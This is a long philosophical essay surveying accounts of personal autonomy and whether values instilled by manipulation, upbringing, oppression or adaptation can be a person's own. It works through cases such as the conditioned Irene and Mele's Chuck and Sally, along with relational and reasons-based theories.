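In *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, Copp (2007) argues that ordinary socialisation does not undermine autonomy. On his view, an autonomous person governs her life by her values, which are stable concerns and policies that affect how she feels about herself. People who had never lived in a society would probably have no values in this sense. Without a culture or shared rules of cooperation, they would be unlikely to develop rich concepts such as friendship, and their needs would direct their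 lives. Copp allows for possible exceptions but concludes that socialisation normally makes people capable of governing themselves.

Copp contrasts children with Mr Lonely, an unhappy man who joins a religious cult and gradually takes on its values. If members subtly threaten to reject him unless he conforms, they manipulate him and compromise his autonomy. If nobody intends to pressure him but he fails to notice his values changing, he is still less than fully autonomous, because he could have controlled the change and didn't. Copp's judgment here is further evidence that autonomy can suffer without a manipulator. But if Mr Lonely sees what is happening and allows it because he values friendship, his autonomy need not suffer.

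A young child differs from Mr Lonely because she is not yet an agent who controls her life, so there is, Copp writes, "no autonomy to undermine". He compares her to a robot whose makers implant values in it before switching it on. He thinks the robot might be autonomous if it later governed its life by those values and met the other conditions for autonomy.

This identifies a real difference between a child and Irene, who already had an outlook of her own and could assess new values when the charity started work. But if it were the only difference that mattered, we would have to excuse too much. Suppose a sect raises a girl from birth to feel terror whenever she questions its teaching. She has no earlier autonomy to lose, yet at thirty she hardly governs her own life. Copp can explain this because he also holds that an autonomous person must be able to reconsider her values. But his explanation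 depends on what her upbringing left her able to do as an adult, not on her having been a child when it began.

In their 2008 book *Moral Responsibility, Authenticity, and Education*, Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers test a child's first values by asking whether the values, and the methods used to instil them, are compatible with the child's later being responsible for what she does. Teaching a toddler to notice when other children are hurt would pass, even if it took a lot of praise and repetition, because someone who never noticed could hardly respond to moral reasons. Instilling obedience would fail if it left the child unable to act against orders. Parents can use praise in both cases, so the method alone doesn't distinguish education from indoctrination.

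The test does not favour admirable ideals as such. One child might grow up devoted to helping the poor and another to military honour, and both could become responsible adults. The test would be too lenient if we applied it to adults, because the charity left Irene fully able to act responsibly. Haji avoids this problem by distinguishing an initial childhood stage of moral agency from a later, evolved stage. According to Mele, Haji holds that a responsible agent doesn't need a past, but if she has one, it must be of the right sort.

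It is hard to say when the childhood stage ends. Mele considers two children at about the age when they first become responsible for anything. Mickey is a nice little boy who does something kind for a playmate. Mike does the same, but he was a rascal until manipulators replaced his values overnight with values like Mickey's. McKenna has suggested that it doesn't matter how such young children acquired their values, since it was a matter of luck for both. He suggests that the content of the values matters instead, because some values are so objectionable that they impair moral agency.

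Mele is very reluctant to give Mike credit, and he supports this by imagining the opposite change. If manipulators gave Mickey the rascal's values and he gleefully did something nasty the next morning, it would seem unfair to blame him. Mickey was not yet responsible for his old values, but he had a little control over them because he had learned from the consequences of his behaviour and adjusted it. The new values were also very different from the old ones, and without them he would probably not have done anything nasty.

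This makes Copp's contrast less sharp. A baby may have no autonomy to undermine, but a five-year-old already has some of an adult's control, and a twelve-year-old has much more.

### Which differences survive

Suppose Nadia's parents took her to deliver food parcels from the age of three. They were warm when she shared her toys and cool when she grabbed someone else's. As an adult, she is as devoted to relieving poverty as Irene is. Her parents had a purpose, and like the charity, they attached pleasant and unpleasant feelings to the things they wanted her to care about. At three, she could not assess this training, just as Irene could not assess the conditioning.

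But Nadia's devotion did not replace a settled outlook, and she became better able to assess it as it developed. At fifteen she could ask her parents why they cared so much about other people's dinners, and she met friends whose families spent their Saturdays differently. Irene's conditioners gave her no comparable opportunity while they were changing her. They replaced what she cared about most within months, although she was an adult and they could have argued with her instead.

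These differences are matters of degree: how developed the replaced outlook was, how well the person could assess the influence, and how much opportunity she had to reconsider the result. If Irene spent the next twenty years questioning her devotion and kept it, her position would be much closer to Nadia's. The girl from the sect might be worse off than Irene, even though her values came from her upbringing and Irene's from manipulation.

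Differences of degree are enough to reject the second premise. Pereboom's cases move from manipulation at the press of a button to an ordinary life in a few steps, and even if each step makes only a small difference to how far the person's values are his own, the differences can add up. An objector could instead make the weaker claim that manipulation makes an ideal less a person's own and that upbringing does too, to some extent. Patrick Todd similarly argues that opponents of compatibilism about responsibility need only claim that Ernie is less blameworthy, not blameless. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reply that compatibilists can accept that determinism reduces responsibility without giving up their view. Defenders of historical accounts can likewise accept that nobody's ideals are entirely her own and still hold that Nadia's are more her own than Irene's.

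## Relational accounts of autonomy

At fifteen, Nadia could question her parents about their values and compare those values with the ones her friends' families held. If her parents had punished her for asking, or kept her away from her friends, she might have grown up with the same devotion to the poor but much less chance to reconsider it. Relational accounts give other people a larger role in autonomy than Frankfurt, Dworkin, Christman or Mele did. The feminist philosophers who developed most of these accounts distrusted the picture of the autonomous person as a self-made man who needs nobody. They also wanted to explain how oppression can damage someone's self-government even when nobody coerces her and she reasons well.

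### Causing autonomy and being part of it

The word "relational" covers two claims. The causal claim is that relationships help people develop and keep autonomy. Annette Baier calls us "second persons" because other people formed and cared for each of us first. A child learns to think about what she wants partly by talking to adults who ask her, and an adult who never hears a different opinion may stop doing so. Many defenders of content-neutral accounts accept the causal claim. Diana Meyers, for instance, thinks autonomy requires a set of skills, and that Western upbringing tends to make women better at discovering what they feel and men better at setting their own direction.

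The constitutive claim is that autonomy partly consists in standing in certain relations to other people. Good coaching may cause a swimmer to be fast, but her being the fastest in the club consists partly in how fast the others swim, so she could lose that position without slowing down.

Marina Oshana imagines two women who come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological processes, but only one lives in a society that gives her no way out of that role. Khader (2020) explains in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* that constitutive accounts allow us to say the woman who has a way out is more autonomous, although the two have identical minds. Oshana locates the difference between the women in their present circumstances, whereas Mele located the difference between Ann and Beth, who also matched psychologically, in their pasts.

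### Oppressive norms that people absorb

Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well at university and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure. She has absorbed the idea that a woman's worth depends on her appearance, and she judges herself by it much as she would by an ideal. Benson uses the example against Christman's 1991 test. The idea is so ingrained that she probably wouldn't have resisted it even if she had noticed herself acquiring it, so Christman would have to count it as her own.

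In a 2000 article, Natalie Stoljar defended what she called the feminist intuition, that preferences shaped by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous. The student can reflect on her beauty treatments, approve of them and defend them confidently to her friends. But she does all of this by a standard that is false and bad for her, and Stoljar thinks an account that ignores the standard's content will miss the problem. One worry is that people hold many false and harmful standards that still seem to be their own.

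Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife is a more extreme case. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and treats her own friendships as insignificant compared with it. She tends not to form interests, values or ideals of her own, and when she does, she treats them as less important than his. She shows no ambivalence about any of this, so Frankfurt would have to say that her deference is her own. Hill thinks she makes a moral mistake, because she fails to respect herself as her husband's equal. But we can doubt her autonomy without accepting that judgment, since someone who hardly forms any values has little to govern herself by. The student has plenty of values, so this explanation doesn't apply to her.

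By 2014, Stoljar was putting more emphasis on circumstances. She argued that an autonomous person must be able to go against oppressive norms without loss. If the student's friends and future employers would think less of her without make-up, she lacks this freedom, whatever she thinks of the norm. This requirement is demanding, since few people could ignore every unfair expectation at work without losing something.

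### Living under another person's authority

Oshana thinks autonomy requires actual power over the central matters of one's life. Her examples include feudal serfs, whose daily affairs the lord of the manor controlled. She also describes a woman living under the Taliban who is not allowed to support herself, has no legal custody of her children and can travel only with a male relative and with permission. Any show of independence would bring swift punishment. The woman may endorse her way of life completely, but Oshana says it continues only because other people allow it.

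In Oshana's view, the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". But she counts a newly released prisoner as autonomous even if he wants to go back to prison, provided he is rationally competent and now lives in suitable conditions. So unlike strong substantive accounts, hers doesn't restrict the content of an autonomous person's preferences.

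Oshana's account also concerns global autonomy, so a serf could lack autonomy as a person and still hold her religious faith autonomously. This limits what we can infer from the account about whether someone's ideal is authentic.

Some people in terrible conditions also seem to govern themselves unusually well. Meyers writes of "firebrand, adventure-loving resisters" who thrive on opposing the norms around them. Oshana can answer that such people have courage and convictions of their own but still lack control over their lives, and that this control is part of what they are fighting for. That description is fair, but it is harder to decide whether to call what they lack "autonomy" or "freedom", and much of the dispute about relational accounts depends on that choice.

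### Self-worth and answering for oneself

In Benson's best-known example, a passionate and excitable woman is prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a doctor whom she trusts, decides that she is "hysterical" and treats her as mentally unstable. She comes to believe him, loses confidence in her own judgment and feels helpless. (Making someone doubt her own sanity is now often called "gaslighting", though the husband may be sincere.) Her reasoning is intact, and she has what look like good grounds for believing him, since the medical profession agrees. She therefore has no reason to resist the way her beliefs about herself changed. Benson concludes that she lacks autonomy because she no longer sees herself as competent to answer for what she does.

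Relationships clearly caused this loss, but it is less clear that they are part of what she has lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions enslaved people who escaped and kept trusting their own judgment while everyone with power over them denied that they were capable of judgment. If they had the self-trust that autonomy requires, other people's recognition would seem to be a common cause of self-trust rather than a component of it. Benson could reply that he requires only that a person regard herself as able to meet demands she thinks others might appropriately make. A person who escaped slavery could do that while rejecting every demand a slaveholder made.

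Andrea Westlund defines autonomy as a disposition to hold oneself answerable to other people's criticism. She compares two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position, and counts as autonomous only the one who is prepared to respond to critics, even if their arguments never convince her. The Deferential Wife would almost certainly fail this test, because any answer she gave would rely on her husband's reasons. Westlund calls answerability relational because a demand for justification is something one party makes of another. Khader nevertheless classifies it as an internal condition, since it doesn't require any actual critics.

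Westlund's test excludes no way of life, so devout people can count as autonomous. Stoljar thinks it is too easy to pass. Benson's student, for example, could use the standard that oppresses her to explain exactly why appearance matters and answer every objection. In *Answerability*, Stoljar (2018) argues that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy.

Catriona Mackenzie suggests that these philosophers are describing different dimensions of autonomy. Self-determination concerns the freedom and opportunities a person has, which is Oshana's subject. Self-governance concerns the skills she needs to make decisions and carry them out. Self-authorisation means regarding herself as entitled to decide and speak for herself. A political prisoner may have very little self-determination but much of the other two, whereas the doctor's wife mainly lacks self-authorisation.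 Separating the dimensions makes it easier to say what has gone wrong in each case, but it doesn't settle how much of each a person needs, or what to do when improving one makes another worse.

### The fox and the grapes

Oppression can also affect what people want by limiting what they can get. An adaptive preference is one formed by adjusting to limited or unjust options. Jon Elster's standard example comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Elster distinguishes this from learning. If the fox had tasted a grape and found it sour, he would have had a reason to change his mind. Instead, an unconscious process relieves him of the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

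Other writers apply the term to people who never wanted the alternative. Martha Nussbaum discusses Vasanti, a poor working woman in India whose husband beat her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something that women dependent on men have to put up with. She may simply have grown used to the life available to her, rather than turning away from an earlier hope of something better, as the fox did.

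Marilyn Friedman argues that some adaptive preferences are autonomous, though many philosophers assume otherwise. She argues that a woman may stay with an abusive husband because of religious or moral norms about marriage that she cares about. Pressure makes her choice less likely to reflect her deeper concerns, but it still can. Friedman counts such a woman as autonomous, though less so than someone who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

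In her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Serene Khader separates adaptation from autonomy altogether. She is concerned with preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in conditions unfavourable to it, and that she would probably change if she had better conditions and a chance to scrutinise them. Suppose a woman in a poor household eats last and too little, and prefers it that way because her sons need their strength. She may have thought hard about this and may hold the preference autonomously. It is still bad for her, and an aid worker has good reason to talk to her about it and help the family get more food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this account weakly perfectionist, because it relies on a view about what is good for people. (Whether preferences shaped by injustice can support valid consent, as David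 Enoch asks, is a separate question.)

Adaptation can bypass a person's reasoning as thoroughly as manipulation does, but it doesn't need a manipulator. In the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, nobody put the grapes out of reach to change his tastes. An adapted preference may also depend on the limits that produced it, so the fox might want the grapes again if he could reach them.

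Irene's unease about luxuries is not adaptive in this sense, because she could afford them as easily as before. If she had lost her job and soon come to find expensive restaurants vulgar, that would have been adaptation. If the charity had got her dismissed hoping to produce this result, it would arguably have manipulated her through adaptation. Oppression often falls between unintended adaptation and deliberate manipulation. Perhaps nobody set out to give a particular girl low expectations, but some people benefit from them and help to keep her options few.

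### Disrespect and interference

Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. The women know that seclusion limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on men. They also value the modesty it expresses and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women, and some of their income comes from a shrine that would attract fewer visitors if they abandoned these practices. If constraints like these make people non-autonomous, outsiders may conclude that the women's acceptance of seclusion counts for little, and that the state may interfere for their own good. Humphries (2025) notes in *Defending Relational Autonomy* that many people think accounts like Oshana's are particularly vulnerable to this objection.

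Stoljar calls the underlying problem the "agency dilemma". Severe constraints seem to undermine autonomy, but saying so seems to erase the agency of the people who live under them and disrespect their commitments. A related objection is that autonomy is the wrong standard for some devout people. *Islamist Women’s Agency and Relational Autonomy* tests Oshana's and Westlund's accounts on the women's mosque movement in Egypt, whose members aim to perfect their moral capacities. The article argues that theories centred on self-government cannot make sense of these women's agency. But the women might govern themselves in pursuing an ideal of obedience, and Westlund's account allows for that.

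Khader develops the objection from within feminism in her 2020 article. She targets only constitutive accounts that require better conditions than oppressed people have. On such accounts, oppressed people are by definition less autonomous than their oppressors. Since respect for autonomy is the usual reason for not overriding people's decisions, these accounts weaken that protection for the people who need it most. They also make losses harder to see. If opportunities are part of autonomy, a woman who loses a way of life she cares about may seem fully compensated by new options she never wanted.

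Khader's other argument concerns autonomy as a character ideal, a way people should try to be. Lydia is a lawyer and a woman of colour. She straightens her hair, buys expensive clothes and is careful never to seem aggressive, because colleagues and clients would otherwise think less of her work. If autonomy means taking the opportunities her society offers, she should go along with an unjust expectation. If it means acting as an equal would in a just society, she should ignore the expectation, even though her career would suffer. Khader rejects both pieces of advice. The argument applies less directly to Oshana, who is describing what Lydia's circumstances deny her, not necessarily recommending how she should dress.

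Stoljar responds to the worry about interference by arguing that women need the freedom to reject oppressive norms, and that this does not justify forcing them to do so. Khader answers that coercion is sometimes the best way to secure an opportunity. For example, compulsory vaccination gives people the opportunity not to catch rubella, and Clare Chambers has defended a ban on breast implants partly because it would free women from the expectation of having large breasts. Ruling out coercion therefore requires a further reason. The usual one is respect for the person's autonomy, but this reason is not fully available if she lacks the opportunities that autonomy requires.

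Mackenzie's division of autonomy into separate dimensions helps somewhat, because a woman may lack self-determination while her self-governance is intact. But Khader asks why self-governance should take priority when the two conflict. If the reason is that self-governance is the core of autonomy, we could call it autonomy and call the rest opportunity. She also gives the example of a girl whom sexism has kept out of an advanced maths class, and who attends it only because she goes to the wrong room. If autonomy includes opportunities, the girl seems to have exercised autonomy by attending the class by mistake.

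Weakly substantive views avoid part of the objection. They require a sense of one's own worth, which a nun who has promised obedience can have if she thinks her judgment matters. Fabian Freyenhagen argues that such views are also compatible with a liberal state, provided that reasonable people with different moral and religious outlooks could accept the values built into them. But even a requirement of self-worth could be misused. The doctor in Benson's story destroyed his wife's confidence and could then cite her lack of it as a reason to make her decisions for her. The right response would be to help her recover her confidence, but the requirement itself doesn't imply this.

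Other replies deny that it is disrespectful to say that someone lacks autonomy. We don't insult a prisoner by saying that other people run his life. Khader and McGill suggest that the two sides are partly talking past each other, because many defenders of substantive accounts want the concept that best expresses the need for liberation, while their opponents want one that fits a range of viewpoints, including those of oppressed people. Khader's criticism seems strongest where "non-autonomous" is likely to suggest that a person's thinking is defective. We can say, without casting doubt on a woman's convictions, that the Taliban have taken away her freedom.

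### Irene's situation after the conditioning

The original case leaves open what happens between Irene and the charity after the conditioning ends. Suppose she moves into a house the charity owns, pays most of her salary into a fund its staff manage, and rarely sees anyone who doesn't work for it. If she publicly questioned its programmes, she would lose her home and most of her friends.

Oshana would deny that Irene is autonomous in this house, because the charity has too much power over her. This verdict doesn't depend on the conditioning, since Irene would be in the same position if she lived there after being persuaded instead. If an illness had caused her devotion, she would be better off, because no manipulator would have stayed in her life. But if the charity closed the day after the conditioning ended, the conditioned Irene would be as free of its authority as the ill one.

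The importance of Irene's right to leave depends on what she would lose by leaving. The right means little if she would be homeless that night. She also has to be able to consider leaving. Irene might have somewhere else to go but be unable to think about moving there without dread, much as Ruth felt too guilty to take any doubt seriously.

Westlund would look at how Irene responds to criticism. In the original case she answers objections sensibly, so she probably passes Westlund's test. If she referred every difficult question to the charity's director and repeated what he said, she would be more like the Deferential Wife. The cruel Irene could also pass, by explaining what she admires about domination. An account that requires self-respect might even favour the cruel ideal over the generous one. If the generous Irene came to believe that her own interests counted for nothing, she would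 lack self-respect in a way that the cruel Irene does not.

In *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority*, Westlund (2018) argues that authority over one's own choices depends partly on recognition by others. People exercise this authority when they make promises or give permission, and they can't do so effectively if nobody takes them seriously. Suppose Irene promises a hospital £200 a month. Her sister, who knows about the conditioning, persuades the hospital to ignore the promise because "that isn't really Irene". On Westlund's account, the sister and the hospital reduce Irene's autonomy by acting on their belief that she lacks it. If the sister also convinced Irene that she couldn't trust any of her own feelings, Irene would end up like the doctor's wife.

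Irene's sister can take Irene seriously and still tell her about the conditioning, ask what she makes of it, and disagree with her. Lee (2022) recommends Westlund's approach for cases like this, in which a person's own sense of her autonomy conflicts with other people's verdict. People who start by asking Irene for her reasons don't have to assume that either the conditioning or her sincerity settles the matter.

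Suppose that after two years Irene rents a flat, takes control of her money and makes friends who think she gives away too much. On Dworkin's earlier formula, the verdict on her devotion stays the same, because it depends on whether her past conditioning subverted her reflection, and the move does not change her past. On Oshana's social condition, she lacked autonomy in the house and may have it in the flat. By the same condition, the persuaded Irene, whose ideal has an excellent history, could lose her autonomy if she married someone who controlled her bank account and decided whom she saw.

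But on the day Irene moves into the flat, she has the same feelings and reasons as the day before. The move gives her more control over her life, but it is hard to believe that it makes her devotion more authentic. If she spends the next year arguing with her new friends, takes a holiday to see what it is like and still wants to give, there is a better case for calling the ideal her own. The causal claim is enough to explain this, because her new relationships would have helped her assess an ideal that she had no chance to assess when she acquired it.

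## When manipulation produces morally admirable ideals

Alfred Mele's "One Good Day" differs from most philosophical stories about manipulation, which end in a murder. Chuck goes to bed ruthless, and overnight manipulators replace his values with those of Sally, who is kind. He wakes up wanting to help people and approves of this desire. Suppose he gives up his day off to drive a frightened neighbour to hospital, and Sally, whom nobody has manipulated in this story, does the same for a neighbour of hers. As Wenzel explains, the two have roughly the same relevant states of mind that day, yet Mele finds Sally praiseworthy but not Chuck.

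Mele treats the case as he treats "One Bad Day", in which Sally wakes up with Chuck's values and kills someone. In both stories the agent acts on values that manipulators have just installed, so Chuck deserves no credit and Sally no blame.

This verdict is about credit, and someone could accept it and still think the kindness is Chuck's own. But a natural explanation for withholding praise is that the kindness seems to belong to Sally. The explanation can't simply be that Chuck is acting out of character. Arden Ali discusses Thomas Hurka's example of a companion who stops in the street to give $20 to someone in need, apparently out of concern for that person. Hurka's view implies that the gift is fully praiseworthy even if the companion is usually mean to strangers. Chuck differs from the companion because other people instilled his concern in him.

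In *Quality of will and radical value reversals*, Björnsson offers a way to explain away doubts of this kind, though he discusses only blame. In his example, manipulators give Billy, a good father, selfish values overnight, and Billy leaves his three young children home alone to go golfing. Björnsson thinks people are to blame for something bad if it happened, in a normal way, because their will fell short of what morality demands. He suggests that Billy seems innocent because the overnight change is so remarkable that we treat it as the explanation of what happened and his selfishness as only an intermediate step. Similarly, most people would say that a house burned down because lightning struck it, while a fire engineer might say that it burned down because it had no lightning rod. When Björnsson focuses on the fact that Billy could have stayed at home, Billy seems to him somewhat to blame.

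Similarly, the manipulators' work is so striking that we easily forget the neighbour reached the hospital because Chuck cared about her. Björnsson also allows that blame for one action may reflect many earlier failures that led to it, and credit may work the same way. Sally's kindness today comes from years of making an effort for other people. Chuck has no such record, so perhaps he deserves some praise, but less than she does.

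### Wolf's asymmetry

Susan Wolf's work suggests a bolder defence of Chuck. In *Asymmetrical freedom*, Wolf (1980) argues that praise and blame have different requirements. Someone who does the right thing for the right reasons is free in the sense that responsibility requires, even if she could not have done otherwise, whereas someone who does the wrong thing is responsible only if she could have.

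Wolf argues that when we imagine a person acting well, we imagine that her interests determine what she does and that good reasons determine her interests. If nothing determined her actions, she could not act well in this way, so this sort of determination can hardly threaten her freedom. *Freedom and Reason*, a critical discussion of Wolf, asks whether a free action requires several possible courses of action, and whether a free agent must be the ultimate source of what he does. Wolf answers no to both. The second answer matters more for Irene, because the charity is a source of nearly everything she now does.

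JoJo, the tyrant's son who endorses his father's values, illustrates the other half of the asymmetry. He meets the conditions of what Wolf calls deep-self views, which hold that a responsible person's will controls his actions and his deeper self controls his will. Wolf still excuses him, though *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) reports that ordinary people's judgments do not seem to support her.

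Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, argues that responsibility requires sanity, which includes the ability to understand and appreciate right and wrong. She excuses JoJo because he lacks this ability, not because he did not create his deeper self. Nobody creates herself, so requiring that would excuse everyone. If JoJo's father had trained him just as one-sidedly to be gentle, and he had understood what is wrong with cruelty, Wolf would have had no reason to excuse him.

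Her view therefore treats Mele's two stories differently. Sally is not to blame on her bad day if her new values leave her unable to appreciate the reasons against killing, but Chuck can deserve praise on his good day. Mele denies that either is responsible. Frankfurt would hold both responsible, unless he thought their new values were too poorly integrated to count as their own.

Wolf's subject is responsibility, but we can extend her reasoning to ideals:

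1. To govern oneself is to be able to recognise and act on the reasons that really apply to one, including moral reasons.
2. Someone with a good ideal can have this ability however she acquired the ideal.
3. So manipulating someone into a good ideal need not make the ideal alien to her.

### Is self-government the ability to act on good reasons?

In *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, Knutzen (2020) defends a version of the first premise, arguing that autonomy centres on responsiveness to genuine reasons and values, and that authenticity is secondary. This gives self-government an obvious point, because controlling one's life has little value if one can't tell what is worth doing with it.

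But Knutzen also thinks that several distinct concepts are called autonomy, including authenticity and independence from other people's wills, and that a good theory should connect them without reducing them to one. One of his illustrations shows how different they can be. In Sophocles' play, Antigone buries her brother in defiance of the king, and the chorus says that she goes down to Hades "of her own law". She may also have been right to bury him, but the chorus is describing whose law she followed.

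Reasons also leave a lot of room for choice between ideals. Morality forbids Irene to exploit poor people and arguably requires her to give them something, but it does not require her to make relieving poverty the centre of her life. She could have become a nurse, or taught music to children and given away a tenth of her income. If all these ideals are good responses to her reasons, her ability to respond to reasons doesn't explain why she has this one. She has it because the charity chose it for her. So the first premise seems more plausible for basic decency than for ideals.

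In *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry*, Mayr (2019) defends a restricted version of Wolf's asymmetry that fits this distinction. He argues that moral norms can forbid us even to treat some actions as genuine options. A good nurse doesn't consider whether to steal from a sleeping patient, and she is no less free if she couldn't bring herself to do it. Irene could say the same if she could no longer humiliate a beggar. But no moral norm forbids her to consider a smaller donation. If she can't even consider one, her inability is a limitation, and Mele's worry about values that a person cannot shed still applies.

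### Good ideals and the reasons for them

The second premise is also only partly true, because manipulation can give someone a good ideal without enabling her to see what is good about it. Nomy Arpaly's account of praise in *Moral Worth* helps to separate the two. She holds that a person deserves moral praise for a right action if she did it for the reasons that make it right. Kant's prudent grocer doesn't deserve this praise, because he charges fair prices only to protect his profits. Arpaly adds that even if an invisible hand ensured that the profit motive always led to right actions, his acting well would still be morally accidental. This matters for Irene because her conditioning, if successful, might be very reliable.

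Wanting to do right is not enough either. Arpaly imagines Ron, an extremist who would like to kill Tamara. He refrains because he thinks it wrong to kill a fellow Jew, though he sees nothing generally wrong with killing. Ron does the right thing because he thinks it is right, but Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why he shouldn't kill her.

A person also doesn't have to believe that she is doing right to deserve praise. Huckleberry Finn thinks he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and he despises himself when he can't. On Jonathan Bennett's reading, Huck is merely soft-hearted. Arpaly prefers a reading on which Huck, after talking to Jim day after day on the raft, has come to perceive him as a person like himself. Huck couldn't put this into words, but he is responding to what makes it wrong to turn Jim in, and Arpaly thinks he deserves praise for it.

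Irene could be like either version of Huck. The charity taught her to feel warmth at pictures of people in need. If her devotion is nothing more than that warmth, her ideal merely happens to be good. We would expect her to respond to an appealing child in a photograph but not to a bad-tempered old man who can't pay for his heating. If all the pictures had shown people of her own nationality and she cared only about them, she would be rather like Ron.

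But the warmth may have led her to pay attention. Once she stops looking away from poor people, she may notice that being cold is as unpleasant for them as it would be for her. She would then give for the reasons that make giving right, and Renzo's complaint about doing the right thing for the wrong reason would not apply to her donations. She compares aid programmes carefully, which supports this reading, since someone who only wanted the warm feeling would have little need to know which ones work.

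Her unease about luxuries is harder to defend. The moral reason to skip an expensive meal is that the money could do more good elsewhere. If she feels just as uneasy about a meal that would otherwise be thrown away, she isn't responding to that reason. So part of her ideal may respond to reasons while another part is only a conditioned reflex.

It also matters what Irene was like when she was selfish. Arpaly distinguishes people who do not perceive a moral consideration from people who perceive it but don't care enough. An example of the first is a mother who can't grasp, however often people explain it, what could be wrong with running her adult son's life. An example of the second is Mary, who feels guilty about keeping a friend's book, but not guilty enough to go to the post office in freezing weather. If Irene was like Mary, the conditioning brought her feelings closer to something she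 already believed, so the new ideal had some basis in her. If she was like the mother, the charity also had to make her perceive the moral consideration.

Chuck does better on Arpaly's account than on Mele's. She thinks Huck deserves praise because he responds to moral reasons, even though he did nothing in particular to acquire this ability. If Chuck drives his neighbour to the hospital because he sees that she is frightened, he seems to meet the same condition. In real life, one good day would be weak evidence that someone responds to moral reasons. Arpaly mentions Emma Bovary, who takes up charity after an illness, apparently because she loves the romance of being good, and forgets about orphans when she finds a new lover. Mele's story removes this doubt about Chuck by giving him Sally's values.

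So the second premise is true of at least some manipulated people. But a person's ability to appreciate reasons doesn't yet make a particular ideal her own. Suppose a hypnotist makes a schoolgirl believe that 17 times 24 is 408. The belief is true and she knows how to multiply, but so far she believes it only because of the hypnosis. Once she does the multiplication and gets 408, she has her own grounds for the belief, even though it originated in hypnosis. Similarly, Irene may be able to appreciate the reasons for relieving poverty and still, for now, hold her ideal only because the charity conditioned her.

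### Making the ideal her own afterwards

Suppose Irene finds the charity's files, is furious for a week, and then goes on giving. *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life* (De Marco, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that she has now chosen the ideal for herself. It describes a case that is almost the reverse of Irene's. Jane has devoted her life to relieving poverty. While she is under anaesthetic, a neurosurgeon secretly makes her miserly and makes her approve of being miserly.

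Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman adapt Christman's later test to cases like this. They hold that Jane is fully responsible for her miserly actions only if she would not feel alienated from her miserliness after sustained reflection on how she acquired it. If the surgeon had also made her unable to repudiate her miserliness, they would say she had lost a capacity needed for adequate reflection.

De Marco therefore changes the case so that Sadie can repudiate her new miserliness and still has some aversion to surgeons implanting desires in people. But her surgeon has weakened this aversion enough that, if she found out about the operation, she would resent it without feeling alienated from the result. Her general capacity to reflect is as good as anyone's. De Marco thinks she is still not fully responsible for her miserly actions, and that the same would be true if a natural force had changed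 her.

If Sadie's acceptance isn't enough to make her fully responsible for acting on her miserliness, Irene's acceptance is a doubtful basis for calling her generosity her own. The cruel Irene might find the same files and accept her cruelty too. If a person would approve of whatever ideal a manipulator gave her, her approval is weak evidence that the ideal is hers.

Relying on a single decision also brings back the regress that troubled Frankfurt. Mikhail Valdman holds that an action is autonomous only if the person has deliberated about whether the desires behind it are worth keeping. Gerald Taylor (2015), in *Human Flourishing and Autonomy as Passive*, finds the regress in this view because the deliberation seems to require earlier deliberation.

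Taylor prefers Sarah Buss's health-based account, which doesn't require people to approve of their motives. Caring about poor people is hardly an affliction, so on this account Irene might be autonomous from the start. But this answer comes rather easily, and Taylor himself thinks Buss must add an account of how autonomy develops before she can deal with manipulation.

Living by the ideal for years is more promising than a single decision, provided that those years give Irene a chance to test it. Perhaps her brother's business fails and she has to choose between helping him and keeping up her donations, or a programme she has paid for turns out to do harm, or she falls in love with someone who thinks she is a prig. The charity arranged none of this, and she can't deal with it well without using her capacities to assess and revise her values. The conditioning bypassed these capacities when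 it gave her the ideal, but they may be among the reasons she has kept it.

If she revised the ideal, that would be even better evidence. She might decide that her unease about restaurants was silly, give away a fifth of her salary instead of half, and start campaigning for better housing law because she no longer thinks charities can solve the problem. The charity might not like the result. A clever enough manipulator could have foreseen these changes, as Diana foresaw Ernie's whole life, but they would still have resulted from Irene's own assessment of the evidence.

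A sceptic will reply that this review can't independently check the charity's influence, because Irene carries it out with the same faculties that the charity altered. She judges her generosity by how much it helps people, and she cares about helping people because of the conditioning.

This reply is much stronger for Chuck than for Irene. On the morning of his good day, Chuck has hardly any values except the ones the manipulators gave him. The charity changed less of Irene. She remembers what her old life was like and what she enjoyed about it. She can still recognise a bad argument, and she may always have disliked people who tell others how to live. All of these could lead her to reject the ideal, so it counts in the ideal's favour if she still holds it after considering them. Her later friendships and disappointments give her further ways to check it. Like everyone else, she has to examine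 her values from a standpoint that other people have influenced.

The cruel Irene can say some of this too. If she has seen what domination does to people, thought about it for ten years and still admires it, a content-neutral account may have to allow that the ideal has become hers. Wolf would answer that reviewing an ideal is worth little if the reviewer can't recognise what is wrong with it. That seems right, and it gives us more reason to trust the generous Irene's review, but it doesn't show that the cruel Irene's ideal is not her own.

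However, later ownership isn't retroactive. Even if the ideal becomes Irene's in the fifth year, it may not have been hers in the first, and she has still never agreed to the conditioning.

### Making people better in secret

Some philosophers have considered doing to whole populations roughly what the charity did to Irene. Moral bioenhancement would use a biological intervention to improve people's moral attitudes, motives or dispositions, for example by putting an empathy-increasing drug in the water supply. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that people need it to prevent "ultimate harm", an event that would kill everyone or leave the survivors with lives not worth living. They think that as people become cleverer and technology more powerful, a single malicious person can more easily cause such an event.

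John Harris objects that moral enhancement may undermine people's freedom and therefore their virtue. He would rather improve their thinking. Wolf could reply that if an intervention helped people see why they shouldn't release a plague, and they were then unable to do it, they would have lost no freedom worth wanting.

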